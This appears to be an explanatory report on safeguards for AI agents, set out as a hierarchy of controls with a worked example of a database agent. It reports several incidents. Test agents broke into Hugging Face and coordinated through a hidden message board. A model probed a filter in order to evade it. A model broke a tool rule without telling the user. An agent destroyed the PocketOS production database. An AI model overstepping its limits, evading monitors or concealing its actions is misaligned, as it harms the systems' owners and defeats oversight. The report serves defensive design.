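The agents were looking for solutions to their test questions and targeted Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, as a possible source. Between 10 and 13 July they found user credentials already exposed online and used them with further flaws to break into Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of its production dataset workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

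OpenAI's credentials had also been too broad. Many of the agents shared one credential for Artifactory, and from May they used it to leave files for each other. These files became a message board where agents meant to work separately exchanged discoveries. This didn't require any flaw in the software, so a narrower credential might have prevented it. But it wouldn't have solved the problem permanently, because after OpenAI removed the shared credential in July, the agents found a way to post messages without one.

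OpenAI's follow-up tests support using weaker controls alongside barriers. Agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during this test could fall more than 100-fold when OpenAI used the standard ChatGPT harness and system prompt, neither of which was in place during the incident. Fewer attempts give agents fewer chances to find a flaw in the sandbox. The published figure doesn't separate the effects of the prompt and the harness.

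These cases provide little evidence of how often an ordinary office agent would cause such trouble, because all three involved models that had been asked to hack something, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The rates also can't be compared with each other. AISI's 10 runs out of 122 came from one exercise with open internet access, while Anthropic's six out of 141,006 came from a review of many tests that doesn't include the number with an open connection.

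The cases share one hazard, a task that the agent couldn't complete as intended. Of the test questions discussed on the OpenAI agents' message board, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly implied that there was no permitted solution, and several of Anthropic's runs went wrong after Claude failed to reach its simulated target. Checking that a task is possible, or giving the agent an acceptable way to stop, would reduce its incentive to get around the barrier. This precaution has no obvious equivalent in a carpentry shop, because machines there don't search for ways around their guards when a job goes badly.

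### Design, testing and upkeep

The remedy depends on the state of the barrier. AISI has to install one, so it is building finer network controls and will require staff to justify internet access for each test. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and admits it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. A barrier that was strong enough for last year's agent may also need review.

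Barriers need inspection because they can be misconfigured. Anthropic says checking every internet path before the tests began would have helped reveal the open connection. Without that check, the problem went unnoticed from April until late July, and neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had detected the intrusion. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* lists isolation checks before every evaluation among the measures that followed. Anthropic has also begun blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default.

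Inspection wouldn't have been enough at OpenAI, because nobody knew about the flaws in Artifactory. OpenAI's response was closer to the top of the hierarchy. It stopped running the hacking test and removed Artifactory from the research environment, which eliminated that route. It also required every workload in that environment to run in a small virtual machine. The new design has two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work, so one compromised service shouldn't be enough to reach the internet.

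OpenAI warns that a barrier can also weaken gradually, when several apparently unrelated changes combine to open a gap. It is therefore developing tools that use its own models to attack its barriers regularly. NVIDIA notes that a long-running sandbox collects old credentials and private code, which makes a successful attack more damaging. It recommends deleting and rebuilding the sandbox on a schedule, such as every week.

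Even with good maintenance, someone has to respond when a barrier fails, and OpenAI had several chances to do so. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired Artifactory and restarted the tests, although the leaders in charge of the response hadn't understood why the message board mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs.

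AISI responded much faster. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The fast response didn't make up for the late detection, because the agents had already been acting on the live internet for up to three days.

OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule is an administrative control, and it can fail if the person on call is asleep or reluctant to interrupt an expensive experiment. OpenAI is also working on a system that ends a test automatically when nobody answers, which would turn part of the procedure into an engineering control. People will still have to choose which alerts trigger it and check that it works.

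## Human approval, filter models and training

Approval prompts and filter models fall between administrative and engineering controls, because they can stop an action but depend on judgement. Training is also hard to classify. It changes the agent's own model so that the agent chooses dangerous actions less often.

### Human approval

The harness enforces the pause for an approval prompt, and the model can't skip it, so this part of the safeguard is as dependable as any other software. The protection then depends on how the person responds to the prompt.

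Anthropic reported in May 2026 that users accepted about 93% of permission prompts, and its August post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) calls the underlying problem approval fatigue, meaning that people who click "approve" all day may stop looking closely at what they approve.

An acceptance rate can't show how many dangerous commands got through. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 commands an agent proposes are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse only those 10 and accept 99%. A reviewer who accepts 93% has refused 70 commands, which could include all 10 of the dangerous ones or none of them. To judge the safeguard, a company needs to know what share of dangerous commands reviewers refuse.

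Anthropic tested how reliably people refuse dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each coding session, it replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue seems to explain the decline, but it can't be the whole problem, because about five in six testers failed to refuse the command even early in a session.

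The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. A developer guarding a live database would probably catch more. Anthropic also used the study to justify replacing manual approval as the default. But the catch rate is so low that people could do several times better and still miss most of the dangerous commands.

Even an attentive user can approve a harmful action if the prompt leaves out important information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

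Many users also turn off the prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Users seem to do this because the prompts slow them down, much as workers remove machine guards that slow them down.

Anthropic found that experienced users auto-approve about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users fully auto-approve about 20% of their sessions, and describes the rise in interruptions as small. Experienced users have moved from checking each step to watching the work as a whole. This can be a sensible way to catch an agent that is slowly going off course, but it is much less useful against a deletion that takes less than a second.

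A better remedy is to ask for approval less often. Permission prompts fell by 84% after Claude Code gained a sandbox, though that figure comes from Anthropic's internal use and other companies may see a different one. The fall doesn't show that people examine the remaining prompts more carefully, but there is some evidence that they can. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are surely about taste and not danger, but people are at least reading the plans.

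The AWS and SANS guidance is similar. Help Net Security reports that it calls for high-impact actions to go to a person no matter how confident the system is, and allows low-impact actions to run unattended when confidence is high.

Human approval is best classed as an administrative control. It is a form of supervision in which software makes the agent pause until a person answers. This makes it stronger than a written rule telling the agent to ask first, because the agent can't skip the question. But a company should expect approval to be only as reliable as the person giving it, who may be tired or busy with other work.

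### How a filter model decides

A filter model takes over the reviewer's job. Claude Code's version is called auto mode, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it handles an action:

1. The harness lets through actions that it considers safe, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project folder.
2. Anything else goes to a classifier, a model that answers only whether to block the action. Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
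3. If it chooses to block, the model looks at the same action again and reasons about it before giving a final decision.
4. A blocked action doesn't run. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session the harness turns to the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision. It also keeps text injected into a web page away from the classifier. A separate check scans that text before the agent reads it.

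The second look greatly reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through:

| What Anthropic measured | Quick check alone | With the second look |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless commands blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions, and a company with more at stake might reasonably prefer the stricter setting. The 17% figure is also rough, since it is based on only 52 cases and the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

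In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the agent might overwrite the code's shared history. The request is related to the action but doesn't authorise it. Human supervisors make the same mistake when they assume that somebody must have signed off on a job.

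BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test of this weakness, in which researchers wrote 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for jobs such as cancelling a task or deleting old files. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The harness had let some of these through without sending them to the classifier, but the miss rate was still 70% among those that reached it. A model made the judgements, with human checks. The 17% comes from real work and the 81% from cases chosen to be hard, so the two figures don't conflict. The test does suggest that vague instructions make the filter much weaker.

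A filter can also miss a command's effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool. Auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had requested, but the tool also overwrote the project's source code. In another case, a database update the user had requested also deleted three tables. The paper's alternative records a command's effects in a sandbox and gives the approving model a short report of them. This stopped both commands, and the agent then found a safe way to do each job. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report.

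The newer results for auto mode are better. In the study with paid testers, Anthropic found that auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its block rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. It stopped 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed six that they stopped. Both missed another 110. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, also attacked the filter with artificial examples. The filter missed 12% of these attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward.

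The 17%, 11% and 7% miss rates come from different sets of actions, so they don't show a steady improvement. Anthropic also produced or commissioned all three figures. But the comparison between the filter and people used the same commands, and the gap is far too large to dismiss.

### Whether a barrier that misses is an engineering control

A filter that misses some cases can still count as an engineering control. DGUV found that workers often bypass physical guards, yet guards are still classed as engineering controls.

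However, a filter can miss a dangerous action while working as designed. When a guard fails, something about it has usually changed, and an inspector can find the change. Auto mode has to infer what a user meant by "clean up", while a light barrier beside a press only has to detect whether something has interrupted its beam.

The misses also tend to cluster. Wording that fools the filter once will probably fool it again, and an attacker can keep trying until they find it. Sometimes the agent itself looks for a way past the filter. Anthropic reports that after a filter wrongly blocked code from an early version of Claude Opus 5, the model ran its own copy of the filter, tested parts of its input to find what had triggered the block, and worked around it. Such behaviour occurred in less than 0.01% of the internal activity that Anthropic monitored.

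On balance, a filter model belongs at the bottom of the engineering level. It sits outside the agent and runs without anyone's attention, but it still relies on judgement, so a company shouldn't treat it as a limit on the worst that can happen. If an agent attempts 100 overeager actions a year and the filter misses 17%, about 17 will go ahead, and one of them could be the deletion of the customer database. A correctly configured read-only key would block any attempt to delete it.

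Anthropic gives similar advice, calling auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". This advice can be consistent with its testers catching only 13.6% of dangerous commands, because carefully checking one production change a week is a different job from clicking through 50 prompts in an afternoon.

A filter can also help by choosing which actions a person has to review. In the materials for *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a model reviewed 18 actions by an assistant. It let eight run and referred ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the assigned task. The set was small and scripted, so the model would probably make some mistakes in real work.

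### Training the model

Developers also train models to avoid dangerous actions and to ignore an attacker's instructions. This is similar to a workplace safety course. Teaching alone had no clear effect in the accident studies, but training seems to work much better on models.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most of the tasks could not be solved without escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Better training is the most likely explanation for such a large drop, and hardly any safety courses produce one as large.

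Training has practical advantages over a course as well. Every copy of the model gets it, nobody has to repeat it, and it isn't lost when the conversation is summarised, as a written rule can be. But because the copies are identical, an attack that works on one will probably work on the rest. Test results may also make the model look better behaved than it is. Compared with earlier Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often said it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

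Prompt injection provides the most detailed figures. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on single attempts. After 100 attempts by an attacker who adapted to the model's responses, the figure was 5–6%. Anthropic has since retired that benchmark because its models were scoring too well for the results to be informative. The replacement uses 1,130 attacks that had worked across several models:

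| Model | Attacker succeeds on one attempt | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Not stated | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Not stated | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% |

These numbers aren't comparable with those for Opus 4.7, because the attacks are different and probably harder. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Opus 5.5 says the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test reported. But Opus 5.5 refused less often than any other model in the comparison when the request itself was malicious, so training can improve one kind of safety while another gets worse.

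Low averages can also hide weak spots. In a coding test, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Only 0.56% of the attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, yet the attacker got through at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely get to practise so freely. Testing in only one setting can badly mislead a company. Only 0.45% of attempts against Mythos 5 succeeded in the coding test, but 29.7% succeeded when it was using a web browser.

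Adding auto mode in the browser test cut the figure for Mythos 5 from 29.7% to zero, in 1,290 attempts, and the figure for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%. The filter and the training fail on different attacks, so using both is much better than using either alone. A zero in a test still doesn't mean that no attack could succeed.

Buying a better-trained model resembles substitution, such as replacing an old saw with a safer one, in that it changes the equipment and nobody has to remember anything afterwards. But the hazard is the damage within the agent's reach, and the new model can still delete the same records with the same key. It is less likely to, just as a more careful carpenter is less likely to have an accident with the old saw.

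Switching to a less capable model is closer to substitution, because a model that can't write a working attack can do less damage even if someone tricks it. When the filter on Anthropic's Fable models blocks a risky cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, automatically answers instead. Anthropic found that using the same fallback with Opus 5 made behaviour slightly worse on some measures, since Opus 4.8 is less well trained. Anthropic still judged the combination safer overall because Opus 4.8 is less capable.

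Training is an administrative control because it works only through what the model chooses to do. This classification describes how training fails, and training can still be expected to do more than a safety lecture. For many everyday tasks, it probably prevents more harm than any written rule.

### A restriction the agent can edit

Suppose a company blocks deletion commands in a settings file, but the agent can change anything in the folder that contains it. The block looks like an engineering control because the program enforces it. But if the program accepts the agent's changes to the file, the agent can remove the block and then run a deletion command. The block is therefore an administrative control, because it works only as long as the agent leaves the file alone.

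NVIDIA recommends letting only the user edit such files. A company can also use a program that ignores changes made in places the agent can access, as Claude Code does for some settings. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's settings file can't switch a session into auto mode or turn off permission checks. If someone writes the bypass setting there, the session starts with manual approval instead. Administrators can also fix the starting mode for a whole organisation through centrally managed settings.

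Auto mode also has a rule against agents changing their own permissions, but it works only if the classifier detects the attempt. The rule is useful as a second layer, though weaker than a file the agent has no permission to edit.

### A rule telling the agent to use its sandbox

A company might write "always run commands in the sandbox" in its agent's instruction file. That instruction is an administrative control, even though the sandbox itself is an engineering control. If the agent can run commands elsewhere, the sandbox protects the company only from the commands the agent chooses to run inside it.

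Anthropic found through monitoring that Opus 5 had broken a similar rule about which tool to use. Its instructions prohibited fetching web pages with shell commands. When the permitted tool couldn't open a page, the model reasoned that a strict reading of the rule would be absurd, used a shell command anyway and didn't tell the user.

The sandbox is a real barrier only if the company takes the choice away, for example by running the whole agent inside a virtual machine, as the first version of Cowork did. Anthropic's documentation compares several such environments and explains how an organisation can enforce the one it chooses.

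## A worked example of choosing safeguards for an agent

Suppose a company keeps its customer table in PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, and wants an agent to merge duplicate entries, correct addresses and fill in missing postcodes. Occasionally a job goes wrong in a way that makes clearing the table and starting again look like a solution. The company wants to prevent the agent from deleting the live table. The agent currently connects with a developer's credential, which allows it to do anything, and nobody has written any rules for it.

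### Working down the levels

**Elimination** starts with the source of the duplicates. If the sign-up form lets a customer register twice, a developer could fix it, perhaps in a week, and remove much of the work. The fix wouldn't clean up existing duplicates, and the new form might turn away a real customer who shares a name and address with another. The company could also drop the agent and have staff tidy the table by hand, but that takes far more time, and staff could also delete the table by mistake.

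**Substitution** would give the agent last night's copy of the table and use a separate program to transfer the agent's changes to the live table. The company would pay for storage and for writing that program. Corrections would arrive up to a day late, so the agent couldn't fix an address while the customer is on the phone. The company would also have a second set of names and addresses to protect. If the program replaced the live table with the agent's copy, it would carry over any deletion, so it should transfer individual changes and reject any batch that removes more than a few rows.

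The copy has to be completely separate from the original. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports on a developer who told a Claude Code agent to work on copies, not the live files. One test copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but here pointed to the live files. The agent followed them while clearing out the copy and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. The story comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, but the mistake is easy to make. The developer had told the agent to use copies, but nothing on the computer prevented it from reaching the originals.

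**Engineering controls** would include a credential that can't delete the table. Setting one up might take an hour, but it can go wrong in several ways. PostgreSQL has separate permissions for deleting rows and for truncating a table, which empties it in one step. A developer who removes only the delete permission may therefore leave the agent able to truncate the table. Crunchy Data's *5.8. Privileges*, a copy of the PostgreSQL manual, states that the right to destroy a table comes with owning it and can't be granted or revoked separately, so an agent that connects as the table's owner can destroy it.

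The narrow credential also prevents the agent from removing real duplicates. The agent could mark them instead, and a scheduled program could remove them a week later. The agent still needs permission to change rows, so it could ruin the table by blanking every address. A cap on how many rows it can change in one job would limit the damage.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, guidance from a software security non-profit, recommends narrow tools as well as narrow permissions. Instead of a tool that runs any database command, the agent would get one that merges two records and another that corrects an address. Someone has to build each tool, so a job that nobody foresaw has to wait. Such delays give people a reason to bypass the restrictions. In TechRadar's *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, an employee bypassed a restriction by using a separate token when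 the approved connection blocked an assistant.

**Administrative controls** are the easiest to start with. A rule against deleting the customer table takes a minute to write and blocks almost no useful work. The main new hazard is that people may treat the rule as a barrier and leave the developer's credential in place. The company could also require a colleague to approve every job. Approving 2,000 jobs a year at three minutes each would take 100 hours, and reviewers who see mostly routine requests miss many of the dangerous ones.

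The nearest match to **PPE** is a nightly backup. It requires storage and some staff time for practice restores, but it doesn't interfere with the agent's work. Like the working copy, it gives the company more customer data to protect. It may also make people less careful about what they let the agent do.

### Expected deletions per year

Some simple arithmetic helps to compare the rule with the credential. All the inputs are assumptions:

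| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Clean-up jobs a year | 2,000 |
| Jobs in which deleting the table is tempting | 1% |
| Tempting jobs in which the agent tries to delete it, with a rule | 2% |
| Tempting jobs in which the agent tries to delete it, without a rule | 30% |
| Deployments in which the "narrow" credential wrongly allows deletion | 1% |

Rates of rule-breaking varied widely between tasks in the simulations described earlier, so a company should replace the 2% and 30% with results from its own tests. With these figures, the expected number of deletions is:

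- **No safeguard:** 2,000 × 1% × 30% = 6 a year.
- **Rule only:** 2,000 × 1% × 2% = 0.4 a year, or one every two and a half years.
- **Narrow credential only:** 6 × 1% = 0.06 a year, or one about every 17 years.
- **Rule and narrow credential:** 0.4 × 1% = 0.004 a year, or one every 250 years.

Six a year is a rate and not a forecast, since most companies would withdraw the agent after the first deletion.

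Using the credential along with the rule makes deletions 100 times rarer than using the rule alone, which is a strong argument for the higher level of control. But dropping the rule because the credential is in place would make deletions 15 times more common, so the rule is still well worth the minute it takes to write.

A credential without a rule allows fewer deletions than a rule without a credential, unless people set the credential up wrong in more than about one deployment in 15. A company that has never checked its permissions can't be sure its error rate is below that.

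The figure of 0.004 is also an average across deployments, and no single deployment has that rate. In 99 deployments out of 100, the credential works and the expected number of deletions is zero. In the remaining one, the credential does nothing and the expected number is the full 0.4 a year. A company with a single agent doesn't know which of these cases it is in. GovTech's *Controls for agentic systems*, from Singapore's government technology agency, lists misconfiguration during deployment among the common sources of risk that remain after an organisation has applied its controls.

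Copying one credential template across agents makes the possible outcomes more extreme. Suppose a large company runs 100 such agents. If it sets up each credential separately, it can expect about one faulty credential and a total of 0.4 deletions a year. If it copies one template to all 100, the expected total is the same, but there is a 99% chance of no deletions and a 1% chance that every agent is exposed, with a combined rate of 40 deletions a year.

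Someone can test the credential by making an empty table with the same owner and permissions as the real one, connecting as the agent, and trying to delete rows, truncate the table and drop it. If the test catches nine in ten faulty credentials, the average number of deletions falls from 0.004 to 0.0004 a year. The test takes a few minutes and is worth repeating whenever someone changes the permissions.

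If no one tests the credential, a good rule can hide a fault in it. An agent with a faulty credential and no rule would delete the table after about two months on average. With the rule, it would take two and a half years on average, and during that time the company would probably believe that the database was protecting it.

### How backups change the loss

A backup doesn't change any of these frequencies, but it makes each deletion cheaper.

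Suppose that losing the table for good would cost the company $500,000, while a deletion followed by a successful restore would cost $20,000 in staff time and lost business. Suppose also that one restore in ten fails. The average loss per deletion is then 90% × $20,000 + 10% × $500,000 = $68,000. Combining these assumptions with the earlier ones gives:

| Safeguards | Deletions a year | Yearly loss without a backup | Yearly loss with a backup |
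|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | $3,000,000 | $408,000 |
| Rule only | 0.4 | $200,000 | $27,200 |
| Narrow credential only | 0.06 | $30,000 | $4,080 |
| Rule and narrow credential | 0.004 | $2,000 | $272 |

The backup cuts the loss by 86% in every row. Failed restores account for $50,000 of the $68,000 average loss that remains per deletion, so practice restores are a good use of money. If practice cut the failure rate from 10% to 1%, the average loss would fall to $24,800.

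Two cases show how much depends on being able to restore lost files. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that William Baude, of the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update page numbers and came back from lunch to find that it had deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered the files through Dropbox, so the harm was mostly temporary. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, the producers of a Swedish television series lost the finished season, found that the backup system had failed, and had to recut the season from raw footage. It isn't clear that an agent was responsible, as the broadcaster's investigation blamed "the human factor", but the producers needed a working backup either way.

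### When a rule is enough

Suppose the agent also keeps a scratch table of half-finished matches, which it can rebuild from the customer table in ten minutes. Losing it costs perhaps $10 of somebody's time. At 0.4 deletions a year, the expected loss is $4 a year, so even an hour spent setting up a separate credential would take more than a decade to pay for itself. Either a written rule or no safeguard would be reasonable here.

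*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, also says that an organisation may accept a higher failure rate and use fewer controls where the potential harm is minor.

The harm needs to be reversible as well as small, which rules out even minor leaks. The number of jobs also matters. If the agent did two million a year instead of 2,000, the same rule would allow 400 deletions of the scratch table, and somebody would spend a total of nearly two working weeks rebuilding it.

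### Labelling the fixes after an incident

The hierarchy is also useful after an incident with an agent. The team can tag each proposed fix with its level, a practice already described for ordinary software teams that works equally well for agents. If every fix is tagged "administrative", the fixes would make a repeat less likely, but the agent could still take the same action.

In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent was running in Cursor, a coding tool, on Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder, Crane, writes that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. It searched for a key, found one in an unrelated file and sent the deletion command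 to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups stored in the same volume.

Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that PocketOS's agent had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. The rule the agent later quoted to Crane mentions only commands for git, a program that tracks versions of code. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's explanation of its own mistake isn't reliable evidence of the cause, but the rule's narrow wording and the agent's guess both fit known weaknesses of written rules.

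The key was a badly configured engineering control. PocketOS had created it to manage web domains, but it gave access to the whole account. Crane says that Railway didn't offer narrower keys. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that Railway did, but concedes that the process for creating a key didn't make the right choice obvious. Either way, PocketOS was like the one deployment in a hundred, where only the rule protected the data from the agent.

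Crane and Railway then proposed or promoted a range of remedies, some of which Railway had already built. Neither used the hierarchy, so the levels below are an inference:

| Remedy | Put forward by | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that teach agents how Railway works | Railway | Administrative |
| A clearer choice of access levels when someone creates a key | Railway | Administrative |
| A confirmation step that an agent can't complete | Crane | Administrative, with a pause that software enforces |
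| Keys limited to particular operations and environments | Crane | Engineering |
| A connection for agents with a fixed set of tools and short-lived keys | Railway | Engineering |
| A 48-hour delay before a deletion becomes final | Railway | Substitution |
| Backups kept apart from the data | Crane | PPE |

This is a good list because several of the remedies would work even if the next agent made the same bad guess. The delay is probably the most valuable. It counts as substitution because it replaces an irreversible deletion with one that people can undo. Railway's website already had a delay, but the older interface that the agent used did not. The drawbacks are that the company has to pay for two more days of storage, and anyone with a good reason to erase data at once has to wait.

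Elimination is also nearly absent from the tags. Short-lived keys come closest, since they leave nothing lasting on the computer for an agent to find. PocketOS could have got much of the same benefit for free by deleting the domain key when nobody was using it. The company now has its data back, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The recovery spared it most of the permanent loss, but its customers still spent days rebuilding their bookings by hand.

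Amazon's response to an outage looks weaker. In December 2025 its cloud service for tracking costs failed in one region. The Financial Times linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. It said it had added numerous safeguards but named only mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which is an administrative control. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the review covers access for agents.

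Amazon said the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, so the obvious fix is to narrow the role. Amazon may well have done this without announcing it. If peer review were the only fix, the next over-broad role would cause trouble once a busy colleague approved it.

Prisma, which makes software for working with databases, describes moving its own product up the levels. Older versions warned users that a reset would erase all their data and asked them to confirm. A later version refused the most destructive commands when it detected an agent, until a person consented. Prisma now says that better warnings won't solve the problem, and presents its newest version as a system in which nobody can start the catastrophic action. The company is promoting its own product, so the claim needs independent testing. Still, the newest version is meant to remove a clear weakness of the refusals,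 which work only if the software detects the agent.

### Layers that fail together

The hierarchy helps with choosing the layers for defence in depth, and the arithmetic shows why the choice matters.

The failure rates of the rule (2% of tempting jobs) and the credential (1% of deployments) can be multiplied because the two safeguards fail for unrelated reasons. A model may misread a rule or lose it in a summary, but this doesn't change the permissions a developer has already set. The calculation would be wrong if the two failures tended to occur together, for example if the same careless team wrote an ambiguous rule and set up the credential badly.

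Suppose the company skips the credential and adds a second written rule instead. If the agent ignored each rule in 2% of tempting jobs and the failures were independent, the expected number of deletions would fall from 0.4 a year to 0.008. But the failures are probably not independent. If half of the violations happen because a summary has dropped all of the agent's instructions, both rules fail together in those cases, and at least 0.2 deletions a year will remain however many rules the company adds.

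Stronger controls can share a weakness too. PocketOS kept its data and most recent backups in one volume, so a single command deleted both. Crane describes such a backup as a copy "in the same blast radius as the original". Keeping a backup in a separate account would make losing the data and losing the backup much closer to independent events.

*AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for planning how to deploy agents, asks teams to justify the delay, expense, complexity and new ways of failing that each additional control brings. In the example, this is a reason to spend an hour on the credential before spending 100 hours a year on approvals.

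### Prevention and recovery controls

The hierarchy is less helpful for deciding what to do after the table has been deleted. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* handles this better because it separates prevention controls from recovery controls. The paper concerns failures that arise between agents, but the distinction also works for a single agent. A written rule and a narrow credential are both prevention controls, so the distinction gives no reason to prefer one over the other. However, it makes it easy to see when a company can't recover from a deletion, even if it has three ways to prevent one.

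The two schemes classify some safeguards differently. The report tags a window for cancelling or rolling back an action as a recovery control, whereas Railway's 48-hour delay ranks as high as substitution in the hierarchy. Both labels are useful, because the high rank reflects how little the delay depends on the agent's behaviour and the recovery tag is a reminder that somebody has to notice the deletion within 48 hours.

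The report also has two categories that the five levels lack. Assurance activities check whether the other controls are working, and foundational controls, such as logs and records of identity, provide what the others need. For the customer table, a sensible set of safeguards might be:

| Safeguard | Level | Function |
|---|---|---|
| A credential that can mark duplicates but not delete anything | Engineering | Prevention |
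| A written rule that explains what to do instead of deleting | Administrative | Prevention |
| A test of the credential after every change in permissions | Administrative, or engineering if a program runs it and blocks the agent when it fails | Assurance |
| A nightly backup in a separate account | PPE | Recovery |
| A practice restore every few months | Administrative | Assurance |
| A log of every command the agent sends to the database | No clear level | Foundational |

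Under the earlier assumptions, the rule, the credential and the backup leave an expected loss of $272 a year, before counting any benefit from the tests. Making the agent work on a copy would reduce this further, but the extra program could easily cost thousands of dollars a year to maintain, so it isn't worthwhile for this company. If each deletion cost 100 times as much, as it might at a bank, the remaining loss would be $27,200 a year, and the copy could save more than it costs.

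## Where the comparison with the workplace fails

The case for ranking an agent's written rules below barriers comes down to a short argument:

1. Safety professionals rank workplace rules low because rules depend on the behaviour of the people who have to follow them.
2. An agent's written rules depend on the agent's behaviour.
3. Barriers don't depend on it.
4. Therefore, written rules for agents should rank below barriers.

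The argument has an unstated assumption, that the behaviour it depends on is unreliable. If staff never made mistakes, an employer could rely on signs alone. People rarely state this assumption about workplaces because everyone knows that workers forget, hurry and get bored. Agents are unreliable in other ways, and perhaps not permanently, so the conclusion might not follow even if all three premises are true.

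### Whom the rule protects

An AI agent lacks one of the main motives workers have for following safety rules, which is to avoid getting hurt. A carpenter keeps his hands clear of the blade to protect his own fingers. When an agent follows a rule to leave a database's customer table alone, it protects the company and its customers, and nothing happens to the agent if it breaks the rule.

Workers' self-interest matters less to the comparison than it seems to. Carpenters have every reason to be careful and still reach past moving blades, so self-interest alone isn't enough to keep people safe. Many workplace rules also protect people other than the worker who has to follow them. A speed limit for forklift drivers mostly protects pedestrians, and a limiter on the engine still works better than a sign.

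A bigger difference is that the agent is both the source of the hazard and the reader of the rule. A carpenter who ignores a warning sign and puts his hand near a blade usually isn't hurt, so a workplace rule can fail many times for each injury. But an agent that breaks a rule against deleting a database table causes the harm every time. The same rate of rule-breaking therefore does more damage, which is a reason to want barriers more for agents than for carpenters.

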